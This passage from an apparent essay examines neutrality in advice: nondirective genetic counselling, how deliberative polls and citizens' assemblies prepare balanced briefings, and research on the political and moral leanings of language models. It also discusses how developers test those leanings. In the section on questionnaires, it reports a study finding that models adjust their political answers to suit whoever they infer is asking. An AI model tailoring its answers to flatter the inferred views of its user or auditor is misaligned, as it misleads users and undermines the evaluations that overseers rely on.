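An even list of pros and cons tends to favour whatever an undecided person is already doing, as does an assistant's refusal to discuss meat. This is true even though becoming less committed to giving up meat isn't the same as deciding to eat it.

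This doesn't make the list unfair. If Ana had thought only about the sheds, remembering her grandmother ought to make her less sure, and an adviser who kept her from remembering would be hiding something. The evidence is also mixed. One meta-analysis of programmes for student drinkers found better results when they included such a list, but two of its 12 studies did not use one, and the design of nine others made it impossible to isolate the list's effect. A drinker who wants to stop is also in a different position from someone asking what is right.

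Miller and his co-author Stephen Rollnick responded in 2013 by separating the two methods. They now advise against using decisional balance with undecided clients when the counsellor wants them to change, and recommend it when the counsellor wants to stay neutral, for example with someone deciding whether to adopt a child. They advise against it in the first case because it weakens commitment, which seems to conflict with recommending it for neutrality. The recommendation makes sense if they mean neutrality of treatment and accept that the client may leave less sure than before.

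### How the professions answered

Counsellors mostly responded to such criticism by redefining nondirectiveness. *Attitudes Towards Non-directiveness Among Medical Geneticists in Germany and Switzerland* says there is no agreed definition but gives Clarke's as typical. Under this definition, the counsellor aims to help patients reach their own decisions, not to guide them to an outcome chosen in advance. The counsellor must have a neutral aim and help actively, but may still influence the patient.

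Rogers had moved in a similar direction decades earlier. He came to regret that people had reduced "nondirective" to a technique, and he put more weight on the therapist's attitude. *Nondirectiveness and genetic counseling* criticizes geneticists for borrowing his term without noticing how client-centred therapists had since developed the idea.

The new definition is better in some ways. If a woman's husband is pressing her to end a pregnancy, a counsellor who only reflects her feelings may leave her with his decision. A counsellor who asks what she would want if he had no say is more directive in Rogers's original sense, but gives the woman more control. But the new definition is much harder to test. A researcher can count how often a counsellor gives advice, but can't tell from a recording whether the counsellor had an outcome in mind. Eelen and colleagues object to Rogers's turn towards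 inner attitudes on these grounds, since what the client observes is the therapist's behaviour. They also think that a therapist who can explain why she does something is already directing, and that client-centred therapists direct people while denying it.

*The Directiveness that Dare Not Speak Its Name*, a study of Polish geneticists, reports that the World Health Organization's account of nondirective counselling has two parts: an empathic relationship that helps people work towards their own decisions, and "accurate, full, and unbiased information". The second part is an older requirement, and it leaves counsellors with the problem that the new definition was supposed to avoid, because somebody has to decide whether an unbiased description of Down syndrome begins with heart defects or with family life.

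Another response was to stop promising not to guide. In *shared decision-making*, which is more familiar in other branches of medicine, the professional informs the patient, finds out what matters to her, and helps her towards a choice that fits. *Shared decision making and non-directiveness in genetic counselling* (Elwyn, Gray and Clarke, 2000) compares this approach with the geneticists' norm of nondirectiveness. Shared decision-making is more open about the professional's influence, and it suits a patient who knows she would accept a higher risk of relapse to avoid surgery. It helps less when a patient's values are under-defined, because there may be no choice that already fits them.

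*The relationship of nondirectiveness to genetic counseling* (Weil, Ormond and colleagues, 2006) describes a workshop that American genetic counsellors held on nondirectiveness at their 2003 conference. The norm has nevertheless survived. Several professional societies still include it in their guidelines, Switzerland has put it into law, and British counsellors still use it routinely when seeking consent for genetic tests.

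### Counting an assistant's encouragement

An assistant's developer can test for selective encouragement more easily than Truax could. A therapist can encourage a client with a nod that no transcript records, but everything a text-based assistant does to encourage Ana is in the text. Researchers also no longer have to code every line by hand. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* used large language models to analyse each utterance in 1,573 therapy sessions, and found that clients disclosed slightly more when therapists showed more empathy or did more to explore what clients said. Nobody had assigned those behaviours at random, so the study can't show that they caused the disclosure.

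A small bias matters more when an assistant has many users, but it is also easier to detect. The developer could label each remark users make about meat as a reason for or against giving it up, then count how often the assistant asks for more. Suppose it follows up 51 percent of the reasons for and 49 percent of the reasons against. With 20 remarks of each kind, about what one counsellor might hear in a session, the difference between the two rates would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, far too much to detect a 2-point bias. With 100,000 of each, the standard deviation falls to about 0.2 points, and the bias is obvious.

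She could then vary the encouragement deliberately, as Glynn and Moyers's counsellors did. Half the users would get an assistant that follows up both kinds of remark at the same rate, and the other half would keep the original. If the two groups reached different conclusions, the selective follow-ups had influenced them. Counsellors find it hard to keep the rest of their manner constant in such an experiment, but a developer can come much closer.

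Following up at equal rates is only one way to be even-handed. If Ana gives three reasons about animals and one about her grandmother, an assistant that follows up on every remark spends three times as long on animals. If it instead spends equal time on each side, it gives the one about her grandmother three times the weight of each of the others. A developer who counts follow-ups also learns nothing about the questions the assistant never raised, which is where Clarke found the steering.

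Some of what human counsellors do can't be done through text. When the young man told Rogers that he didn't care, Rogers could see that he was crying, but an assistant reading only his words might have believed him.

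## Balanced briefing materials in deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

A genetic counsellor must decide alone how to describe Down syndrome. Organisers of public discussions make similar decisions when they write a briefing, but often with a committee whose members disagree. The organisers hope that a text both sides have accepted will be balanced, even if nobody can define balance.

Rawls distinguished two ways of relying on a fair procedure. Even a fair criminal trial can reach the wrong verdict, because there is a fact about whether the defendant is guilty. In a series of fair bets, no distribution of winnings is correct in advance, and any result is fair because the bets were. If a negotiated briefing is like a trial, the two sides' agreement is only evidence that it is balanced. If it is like a series of bets, their agreement is what makes it balanced, so it matters a great deal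 who took part.

### Preparing a deliberative poll

The political scientist James Fishkin came up with the deliberative poll in 1988. It is meant to show what the public would think about an issue if people had time to learn about it and talk it over. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* counts more than 150 of them in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. A typical one goes like this:

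1. The organisers choose a topic and survey a random sample of the public about it.
2. They draft a briefing with the main proposals and the arguments for and against each. An advisory committee of people with different views checks it for balance and accuracy.
3. They invite the sample to a weekend of discussion, send everyone the briefing, and publish it.
4. They assign participants at random to small groups. Each group has a trained moderator, who mustn't hint at her own views and tries to make sure that the group covers the arguments on both sides.
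5. Each group agrees on questions to put to a panel of experts who disagree with one another.
6. Participants answer the original survey again in private, along with questions about the event itself, which often include whether the materials were balanced.

America in One Room, held in Dallas in September 2019, followed these steps closely. Its advisory committee included the Republican lawyer Ben Ginsberg and the Democratic strategist Bob Shrum, and experts with opposing views also checked the briefing. During the weekend, groups could send questions to neutral fact checkers.

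Organisers don't always share the work this way. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell report in *Considered Opinions* (2002) that the British newspaper The Independent drafted the briefing and supplied the moderators for the first deliberative poll, on crime. According to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Deliberative Democracy Lab to Demonstrate Deliberative Polling® Method*, the physicist Saul Perlmutter played a key role in organising a demonstration at the 2023 Nobel Prize Summit and chaired the committee that developed its briefing on online misinformation.

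Getting rivals to agree can also make a briefing worse. Suppose a vegan society and a farmers' union have to agree on one page about meat for people like Ana. If either can strike out any sentence, the vegans will remove the claim that good farms treat animals well, and the farmers will remove the description of the sheds. Ana will learn little except that people disagree. If they trade instead, the farmers might accept the description of the sheds in return for a paragraph on rural jobs. That page would be more useful, but how much each side gets depends on how badly it needs a deal. Somebody also has to choose a default in case talks fail. If the organisers plan to use their own draft, the side it favours can refuse every change.

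### What changes over a weekend

The poll on crime brought 301 people to Manchester in April 1994. Luskin and colleagues compared participants' answers to 52 questions before and after deliberation and found that the average answer shifted by a statistically significant amount on 35 of them. Of the 16 questions about punishment, 12 shifted, all towards less punitive views. Average support for sending more offenders to prison fell from 3.68 to 3.19 on a five-point scale. The poll had no randomly assigned control group, though a change in national opinion that large within a few weeks would be surprising.

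Facts participants learned may explain part of this. The share who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50 to 80 percent, and Luskin and colleagues think such facts made supporters of harsher sentences hesitate. The fact about prisons was true and relevant, but a briefing could just as truthfully have stressed how many crimes people commit while on bail. Experts who defended the rights of suspects asked participants to imagine being unjustly accused, but participants could also have imagined being attacked by someone a court had wrongly acquitted.

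Luskin and colleagues also checked whether the small groups had pushed their members towards the view most of them already held. Sunstein has argued that discussion often does this, partly because a group that leans one way hears more arguments on that side. Across 20 groups and five sets of issues, the group moved further from the middle of the scale in 46 of 100 cases.

This is good evidence against group pressure as the main cause, but it doesn't show that the materials were balanced. Every group had the same briefing and heard the same panels. All 20 groups moved towards the middle on police powers, and 18 did on punishment. Something the groups had in common probably moved them, which could have been strong evidence or a slanted briefing.

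America in One Room had a better comparison. A total of 526 registered voters took part, and another 844 answered nearly the same questionnaires without attending and hardly changed their views. The event covered 47 proposals, and Democrats and Republicans started far apart on 26 of them. On 20 of those, the parties' average positions came significantly closer in the short term, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*. Some of the shifts were very large:

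| Proposal | Support among Democrats, before and after | Support among Republicans, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Keep DACA, a programme that shields some immigrants who came illegally as children | 89%, 95% | 36%, 61% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 66%, 88% | 23%, 62% |
| Give every newborn a government bond that grows until the child is 18 | 62%, 21% | 15%, 5% |

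Organisers can point out that a briefing written to help one party would probably not have produced the results in both the first and third rows. That is a reasonable reply to the charge of a general partisan lean, but it is weaker for any single topic, because leanings on different topics can offset each other, as with Grok's answers in the study by Stray and colleagues. On immigration, nearly all the large shifts were towards more sympathy for immigrants and refugees. This does not prove that the immigration briefing was biased, since true information can also cause a one-way shift.

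### Reading and talking

If the briefing itself causes these shifts, its wording matters a great deal. In a 2002 experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, reported in *Disaggregating Deliberation’s Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues tested how much discussion adds to the briefing's effect. All 132 participants had received a briefing on two local issues, whether to expand the airport and whether towns should share tax revenue from new businesses. The researchers randomly varied the order of discussion. Half of the small groups discussed the airport on Saturday morning and tax sharing in the afternoon, and the other half did the reverse. All the groups returned to both issues on Sunday.

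The researchers measured opinion on tax sharing on a scale from −1 (each town should keep its own revenue) to 1 (towns should share some, voluntarily or with state incentives).

| Group | Before | After Saturday morning | End of weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax sharing first | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Airport first | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.23 |

People changed their minds about tax sharing mostly when they discussed it. The briefing alone had little effect, perhaps because many hadn't read it closely. By Saturday lunchtime, correct answers to two factual questions about tax sharing had risen from 27 to 34 percent among those who had discussed only the airport, and from 24 to 64 percent among those who had discussed tax sharing.

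Views changed less on the airport than on tax sharing, and most of that change came before the weekend's formal discussions. Farrar and colleagues suggest that people had already made up their minds about the airport, since the main local paper had run 74 articles on it in the previous year and mentioned tax sharing only seven times.

The table also gives some evidence on whether order changes conclusions. On taxes, the two groups disagreed at lunchtime on Saturday but had almost the same average by Sunday. On the airport they finished further apart, at 0.34 and 0.53 on a similar scale, though with so few people this could easily be chance. The tax result is encouraging for an assistant that covers everything before it stops. But airports and taxes are separate issues, so people had little reason to apply a principle from one to the other, whereas they seem to do this with the train cases.

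A larger experiment in Tanzania separated information from discussion more cleanly. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, surveyed 2,000 adults about what the country should do with newly discovered natural gas. Some watched a documentary about the gas, while others watched it and then spent two days in small-group discussions and question sessions with experts. Both groups learned about the same amount, but only those who took part in the discussions changed their opinions detectably.

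This complicates a finding from Manchester, where people who knew more at the end had generally changed their views more. Everyone there who learned the facts had also discussed them, so learning the facts might have had little effect without the discussion.

Neither experiment shows that a slanted briefing would be harmless, because everyone in New Haven got the same briefing and everyone in the Tanzanian experiment who got information saw the same film. "Discussion" in both experiments also included hearing from experts. And moderators use the briefing as their list of arguments to cover, so an argument missing from it may never come up, even among people who didn't read it.

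The results suggest that a conversation with an assistant about the sheds could influence Ana more than a leaflet with the same facts. This is only an inference, because participants in these events talked to other people, not to an assistant. In Dallas, Democrats' feelings towards Republicans warmed by 13 points on a 100-point scale, and Republicans' towards Democrats by 14. Some of the change in opinion may have come from meeting a likeable person on the other side, which an assistant can't offer.

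### Who chooses the question

Somebody has to choose a question before a committee can balance the answers to it. In Tanzania, a think tank and the researchers convened experts and political leaders, who drew up the six policy questions. One proposal was to pay gas revenue directly to households. Ordinary people initially had mixed views, but support fell sharply among those who deliberated, which brought their views closer to those of the country's policy elite.

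The other results don't fit very well with the objection that the elite had set up a discussion that led people to agree with it. Participants still wanted the gas money spent quickly, which many economists advise against, and they opposed fuel subsidies more than the elite did. However, the choice of questions could have influenced some answers more than others.

Organisers have even more to decide in a citizens' assembly. Assemblies usually last longer than deliberative polls, and members agree on recommendations instead of only filling in a private questionnaire. British Columbia's assembly, for example, had about 160 members who met over successive weekends. A government or parliament usually sets the question, and the organisers then choose who gives evidence.

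Climate Assembly UK shows how much the choice of question can decide before an assembly meets. Six committees of the House of Commons set it up, and in early 2020 its 108 members began considering how the UK should reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. Parliament had already put that date into law, so the members didn't get to decide whether it was the right one. The protest group Extinction Rebellion, which had campaigned for a citizens' assembly, wanted net zero by 2025.

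Four "expert leads" helped plan the evidence, and an advisory panel from interested organisations commented on the plans. The topic was so broad that the organisers split the members into three groups for part of the programme, and only one group heard the detailed evidence on food and farming. The assembly later recommended that people voluntarily eat 20 to 40 percent less meat and dairy.

Ana might find that helpful, but it answers a different question from hers. An assembly on emissions has reason to compare beef with chicken, and chicken causes far less warming per kilo. Someone who replaced beef with chicken would lower her emissions, but she would eat many more animals, most of them from the sheds that horrify Ana. Even with witnesses perfectly balanced on climate policy, the assembly would have had nobody to speak for the animals.

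Even when everybody accepts the question, organizers still have to decide who counts as a rival camp. Presidential candidates or other policymakers were already discussing all 47 proposals in Dallas, so an idea that both parties ignored had little chance of appearing. Because the sample consisted of registered voters, no undocumented immigrants were in the room when participants discussed whether to send them home. Many participants talked about undocumented relatives or acquaintances, which helped, but those immigrants could not raise objections themselves.

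Opposing sides can also share an assumption. If the vegan society and the farmers' union both think that what matters about meat is how animals live, their page will leave out the question of whether killing is wrong in itself, and neither side would notice the omission.

### What organisers say in reply

A briefing that opponents have checked is a large improvement on what people would otherwise read and hear, which is mostly news that suits their views and conversation with friends who agree with them. Organisers can make that comparison without claiming that their briefings are perfectly balanced.

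They can also say that participants help correct the agenda. Moderators ask for arguments that the briefing left out, and groups write their own questions for the experts. This works less well when nobody in the room knows the missing argument. Asking participants afterwards whether the materials were balanced has the same weakness. In Enke's experiments, many people averaged only the numbers they could see, which suggests that participants may rate a briefing as balanced because they can't tell what it omits.

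Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions* draws on Fishkin to argue that the opinions people hold after a well-run deliberation deserve more weight, whether or not they changed, because people have tested them against opposing arguments. This is plausible, and it means organisers needn't treat a large shift in opinion as a success. But it assumes that the briefing supplied the right opposing arguments, so it can't be used to defend the briefing.

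These replies suggest that a negotiated briefing is more like a trial than a series of bets, because the result can be wrong even when the procedure was followed. If the subject is whether to eat meat, most people would think a climate assembly's silence about animals counts against the balance of its briefing, even if all the camps agreed to the text. So we can recognise some failures of balance without being able to define it, just as we can recognise a wrongful conviction without a formula for running trials. Negotiation catches errors that one of the camps would complain about, but it does much less about errors that suit all of them.

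### AI moderators and AI-written briefings

Human moderators are expensive, and by 2019 Fishkin and his colleagues had built an automated one for video discussions. It manages speaking turns and prompts people who have been quiet, so many groups can meet at once. A moderator like this has few opportunities to steer anyone, although it still relies on an agenda that somebody wrote.

In 2024, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the "Habermas Machine", which uses language models to read members' written opinions and draft a statement that the group might accept. Members criticise the draft and the system revises it. People preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the researchers found that the revisions included criticisms from the minority while respecting the majority's position. This helps check whether the system ignores anyone,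 but members could all approve of a statement that had changed their views.

Moderators can also steer discussions, and Spada and Vreeland (2010), in *Participatory Decision Making*, call their role under-examined. In São Tomé and Príncipe, researchers found in 2006 that group discussions about oil revenue largely followed their leaders' preferences. Sandefur and colleagues therefore told their moderators to stay mostly passive and assigned them to groups at random. Participants' opinions didn't move towards their moderator's.

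That test is possible only because human moderators differ. If a single AI system moderated every group and leaned towards one side, all the groups would move together, as they did on police powers in Manchester, and comparing them would not reveal the lean. To test for a lean, an organiser would have to use several systems, or several versions of one, and assign them to groups at random.

The same method would work for briefings. Half the groups could get a briefing that an AI system wrote, and the other half one that rival camps had negotiated. Suppose an event the size of America in One Room did this, and opinions on a 0 to 10 scale had a standard deviation of 3. With 263 people reading each briefing, the difference between the two averages would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.26, and somewhat more because people in the same group influence each other. The organisers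 could therefore expect to detect a difference of one point, but not one of 0.2 points. If they found a difference, they would know that the choice of briefing affected opinions, but not which briefing was biased.

### What an assistant could copy

For common questions such as Ana's, a developer could ask a vegan society, a farmers' union and a few less obvious groups to negotiate a list of facts and arguments. The developer could then publish the list, instruct the assistant to draw on it, and let users send disputed claims to somebody outside the company. This is related to public input into AI companies' rules, but a briefing is more specific than those rules because it covers the claims Ana will hear about chickens.

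Moderators in a deliberative poll also don't make people tell the group what they have decided, which protects people from pressure to agree. Assistants often ask for a conclusion or offer one. The assistant could instead finish without doing either, and Ana could write down what she thinks after closing the app.

Other safeguards are harder to reproduce. A committee can't check a conversation in advance, as it can a ten-page briefing, because the assistant composes its replies as it goes. Even if every fact comes from the agreed list, the assistant decides which ones to bring up and how long to spend on them. A deliberative poll also divides the work among the people who write the briefing, the moderators, the experts and the fact checkers, while Ana's assistant does all four jobs. If it makes a mistake about the sheds, it will probably miss the mistake when she asks it to check.

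Most of all, a private conversation doesn't include people who disagree with each other. In a small group, a farmer who thinks the moderator has skipped his best argument can say so in front of everyone. If the assistant skips that argument, only Ana can notice, and she may never have heard it.

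## The moral and political leanings of language models

An assistant might skip the farmer's best argument even though nobody told it to. Its developer may never have thought about what it should say about meat, but when Ana asks, it still has to raise some consideration first. Researchers have mostly studied such unchosen defaults in politics, where they can compare a model's answers with those of voters and parties.

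### Questionnaires

The simplest method is to give a model a test designed for people, such as the Political Compass Test, which places people on a political map by their responses to a list of statements. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reports that models consistently give left-leaning answers on such tests, although ChatGPT, when asked directly, says it has no political views. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues found in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) that proprietary models score as more culturally progressive than models anyone can download.

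Questionnaires are easy to run and repeat, but few users ask an assistant to choose from a fixed list of answers. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Paul Röttger and colleagues found that models often take different positions when they have to pick an option than when they can answer freely.

Models may also adjust their answers to whoever seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) confirms that all six models tested answer more like Democrats than Republicans under the usual prompts. But it also finds that these results partly reflect what the models infer about the researchers, much as a person might adjust her answers for a pollster she takes for a Democrat. The models do lean toward Democrats' answers under those conditions, but the results may not show how the same models would answer someone else, such as a cattle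 farmer.

### Essays on 212 issues

In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) tested what models write when nobody asks for an opinion. They extracted 212 political issues and thousands of writing requests, such as "write a blog about", from real conversations with chatbots, and removed any wording that took a side. They combined each issue with 1,000 of these requests and collected five responses to each prompt from eight models available in November 2024. Another model then rated every response on a five-point scale from wholly positive to wholly negative.

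They counted a model as having a default stance on an issue if at least half its responses fell into the same category. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini:

| Default stance | Issues |
|---|---|
| Only positive | 12 |
| Mostly positive | 55 |
| Neutral | 69 |
| Mostly negative | 20 |
| Only negative | 24 |
| None | 32 |

All eight models had a default stance on at least 70 percent of the 212 issues, where reliable neutrality also counts as a stance. GPT-4o-mini took a side on 111 issues, about half. Taking a side is harmless on some of these, since 25 of the 212 issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies, and few people want a balanced essay on a topic like domestic violence. Even if GPT-4o-mini took a side on all 25, it also did so on at least 86 other issues.

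GPT-4o-mini wrote most neutrally about topics such as "the ethics of abortion" and "the societal impact of AI", and most positively about topics such as "helping the homeless" and "the reduction of carbon emissions". Some of this difference may come from their phrasing, since "the ethics of" suggests a discussion of both sides and "helping the homeless" sounds like a good deed. An assistant might likewise be balanced about "the ethics of eating meat" and enthusiastic about "reducing meat consumption", although the same essay could have either title.

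For 20 of the issues, Röttger and colleagues could compare the models with American voters who had answered questions on a political website. They scored each group on a scale from −1 (everyone opposed the policy) to 1 (everyone supported it). On legalising same-sex marriage, Democratic voters scored 0.96, Republican voters −0.24, and the models between 0.91 and 0.95. The models were closer to Democrats on 17 of the 20 issues. On ten, they were also more extreme than the voters of either party. For example, Democrats were almost evenly split on the death penalty, while the models scored about −0.5.

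The finding about extremeness is weaker than it sounds, because the scores measure how many of a party's voters or a model's essays take each side, not how strongly they take it. A model would score −1 if every essay argued mostly against the death penalty but conceded a point to its supporters, and a party would get the same score if all its voters considered execution murder. A model could score 0 either by staying neutral every time or by writing half its essays for each side.

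The experiment also tested whether a model could argue against its default. The models usually argued the side they were asked to, but they often added points for the other side. The more positive GPT-4o-mini's default texts on an issue were, the less often it wrote a purely negative one when asked to. An assistant that tries to be neutral by giving Ana the best case for each view may therefore argue one of them less forcefully.

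The eight models were also very similar to each other. On a measure of difference from 0 to 1, no two were more than 0.02 apart on average. If assistants are still this similar, a user who asks a second one for another opinion will usually get the same leaning.

### Ratings from both parties

In *IssueBench*, a rating model decided which essays took a side. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall instead had 10,007 Americans compare answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, without knowing which model had written them (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that people saw almost every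 model's answer as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

Democrats saw the slant too, which makes it less likely that Republicans were simply objecting to answers they disliked. But readers may not notice what an answer leaves out.

The experiment also showed that a default can be easy to change. A short instruction to be neutral made the answers seem noticeably less slanted, especially to Republicans.

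Stray and colleagues' approval ratings are more recent and cover newer models. Like GPT's, the default answers of Claude, Gemini and Llama were more popular with liberals on average, but on a few issues most of the models' defaults were more popular with conservatives. So Ana couldn't infer which way an assistant leans on meat from its average lean.

Stray and colleagues also point out that neither the midpoint of a political test nor the public's average opinion is necessarily neutral. The death penalty divides American voters, but most European countries abolished it long ago. An assistant that opposes it might therefore seem partisan in Texas but not in Portugal.

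### Requests from opposite sides

AI companies have developed their own tests, which need no midpoint because they compare how a model treats users on each side. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. For example, a neutral prompt about the US border is a question about its role in security and the economy, while a charged one is a question about why the military isn't stopping an invasion.

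A grading model gave each answer a score from 0 to 1, where higher means more biased. It checked for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason. GPT-5 scored about 30 percent lower than OpenAI's earlier models, the worst of which scored 0.138. The models stayed close to objective on neutral prompts and did worse on charged ones, especially liberal ones.

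OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. This is a share of all responses, most of which are not about politics. If one response in a thousand were political, 0.01 percent of the total would be a tenth of the political responses. The figure therefore shows that users rarely get politically biased answers, but it is little help in judging how often political questions get biased answers.

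Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and one for an essay defending Republican Healthcare policy. A model does badly if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Anthropic ran 1,350 pairs on six models, all since succeeded by newer ones, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade the results. Some models got a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation.

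| Model | Even-handed | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 | 66% | Yes |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because Claude's system prompt told it to be even-handed, and Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference. Gemini came first without a system prompt. These results fit the users' ratings, in which Gemini also did better than OpenAI's models, although the two studies didn't test exactly the same models.

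Anthropic used Claude to grade Claude, which invites suspicion. It also tried other graders on a smaller sample, and GPT-5 agreed with Claude about even-handedness 92 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent agreement between people in a similar exercise. The two models could still share a blind spot, and the similarity between models in *IssueBench* makes this a serious possibility.

The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one response said only that the issue was complex, or when one side got a much more persuasive answer. Claude gave such pairs lower scores. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on how much weight a grader gives to persuasiveness.

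Stray and colleagues criticise company tests for opaque methods, undefined terms and a narrow focus on American liberals and conservatives. The complaint about opacity applies more to OpenAI than to Anthropic, which published its prompts and grading instructions. Anthropic's later reports on new models still include a section on political even-handedness.

### Moral leanings

Ana's question isn't mainly about party politics. An assistant could treat Democrats and Republicans alike and still have moral leanings. Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported in 2025 that language models facing moral dilemmas are biased towards inaction and towards answering no.

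A bias towards inaction matters most when there is an obvious way to do nothing. If someone asks whether to report a colleague, a biased assistant would tend to advise her to keep quiet. In Ana's case it is less clear what doing nothing means, because it could mean keeping up her habits or leaving the meat on her plate. A developer can spot a bias towards "no" more easily, by asking the same question in opposite ways. If an assistant answers no to both "Should I give up meat?" and "Is it all right to keep eating meat?", its advice depends on the wording of the question.

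A more basic question is whether a model has stable moral priorities at all. Suppose it rates cruelty as worse than disloyalty, disloyalty as worse than sacrilege, and sacrilege as worse than cruelty. These judgments form a circle, so no ranking fits all three. We can rank the wrongs from worst to least bad only if the judgments are *transitive*, meaning they contain no such circle.

Wasson and colleagues, whose test of order effects was described earlier, also checked for this. They used the probability that a model would choose each answer, so they could count a model as favouring one side of a comparison even if it wouldn't choose that side every time. Each of their five models judged 12 sets of comparisons, 60 in all.

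| Requirement | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| A single ranking predicts each choice with a probability of at least one half | 36 |
| A single ranking predicts each choice with a probability of at least 0.9 | 8 |
| The choices look like a mixture of several consistent rankings | 13 |

Among the 36 sets that fit a single ranking, physical harm came first or second in 28, while disrespect for authority and disloyalty were the bottom two in 20. If this pattern carried over to advice, an assistant might give suffering more weight than Ana's ties to her grandmother. The experiment didn't test advice, though, and the same priorities are common among people. In an earlier study using the same kind of comparison, most participants put physical harm first and disloyalty last.

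The order effects described earlier could be drastic. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation, but ranked it second from the bottom when the researchers reversed the options. A model with no firm priorities still gives each user an answer, so it may not be neutral even though it has no moral view to pass on. Its answer to Ana, for example, may depend on whether she happens to mention her grandmother first or second.

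### Noticing what matters

In these experiments, the researchers had already described what was at stake, but an assistant has to work that out for itself. When Ana writes three rambling paragraphs about her week, the assistant has to notice that the stew and the chickens are connected, which is close to deciding what to mention.

Researchers have hardly tested whether language models can find the morally relevant facts of a case on their own. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models. About a third looked at whether models can identify which facts of a case matter morally, but some did so only indirectly, by changing a scenario and seeing whether the verdict changed. Just one paper gave models a raw stream of information and left them to find the morally relevant parts. Three tested whether a model could tell when it needed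 more information.

A newer benchmark, from *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to what a reflection assistant does. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* proposes an assistant that would take a user's description of a dilemma, work out the available actions and their likely consequences, and identify what is morally relevant about each. It would turn abstract values such as loyalty into guidance for the case at hand. For Ana, loyalty might become "don't make your grandmother feel rejected". Galatolo and colleagues found that the openly available models they tested were particularly weak at abductive reasoning, which means finding the most plausible interpretation when nothing follows strictly from the facts.

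Starting with values instead of fixed rules lets the guidance vary from case to case. But an assistant whose list of values included loyalty but not compassion for animals would probably miss what bothers Ana about the sheds. A reasoning test might not reveal a lean, because an assistant that was good at spotting threats to family life and bad at spotting suffering could still get a respectable average score.

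### Where the leanings come from

The most obvious source of these leanings is the training text. Models learn to predict this text, and some views appear in it more often than others. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) reports that in 2025 Ceron and colleagues ran an automatic classifier on the political content of English training data, and it classified most of that content as left-leaning.

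That result depends on the classifier's accuracy. Sakhawat and colleagues found that language models often label neutral news articles as left-leaning, and that they recognised 19 percent of far-left content but only 2 percent of far-right content. If the classifier for the training data made similar mistakes, it would have exaggerated the imbalance.

The text may also favour the mainstream over the fringes. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* reports that models translated European Parliament speeches from the traditional parties of left and right better than those from the radical left and the far right. A model that translates a view poorly might also defend it poorly, though translating is a different task from giving advice.

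Developers then train the model further, often using people's judgments about which of two answers is better. Fisher and colleagues noted that these judgments can carry biases, but a lean could also appear when everyone involved is trying to reward something uncontroversial. Röttger and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fulay and colleagues in which models trained to be truthful tended to lean left. They add that models may support same-sex marriage because developers trained them to be fair and kind, rather than because Democrats support it. Their data can't distinguish these explanations.

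If the explanation about kindness is right, the developer may have aimed for neutrality between parties without achieving it. A conservative could still object that people who rate answers for kindness have to decide what kindness requires, and may decide as liberals would.

Written rules are a more deliberate source of a model's leanings. Anthropic rewards its models for answers that fit a list of character traits, including the view that, on topics that might involve biases, "it's not my place to push humans to challenge their perspectives". Most users would probably welcome this in a conversation about elections, but a Socratic assistant of the kind Lara proposes is meant to challenge people's perspectives. If the rule carried over to moral questions, an assistant might never ask Ana how her Sundays justify a chicken sandwich on Tuesday, and she would be more likely to go on as before.

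A model's country of origin can matter too. Of the four model families in *IssueBench*, only Alibaba's Qwen came from a mainly Chinese developer. Qwen resembled the others on most issues, but it was usually positive about China's political system and often neutral about internet restrictions in China. The other models were more critical of both. The experiment can't show whether training text, human ratings or explicit rules caused these differences.

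Less is known about how leanings vary between languages. OpenAI began its tests for bias with American English and says early results show the same main kinds of bias in other regions. But an assistant could show the same kind of bias in English and Turkish, such as covering only one side of a topic, and still favor a different side in each language.

### Opinions and advice

A model's stated opinion is what it answers when someone asks for its view. Its default in advice is how it helps when someone hasn't said how, including which question it asks first, which facts it adds, and when it sums up. The two can differ. An assistant might decline to say whether eating meat is wrong but still begin every conversation on the subject with the sheds. Another might strongly agree on a questionnaire that animals matter, but then ask Ana about her grandmother.

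We cannot safely infer a model's judgments from its self-reported values. Wasson and colleagues cite research in which such values failed to predict the judgments models later made.

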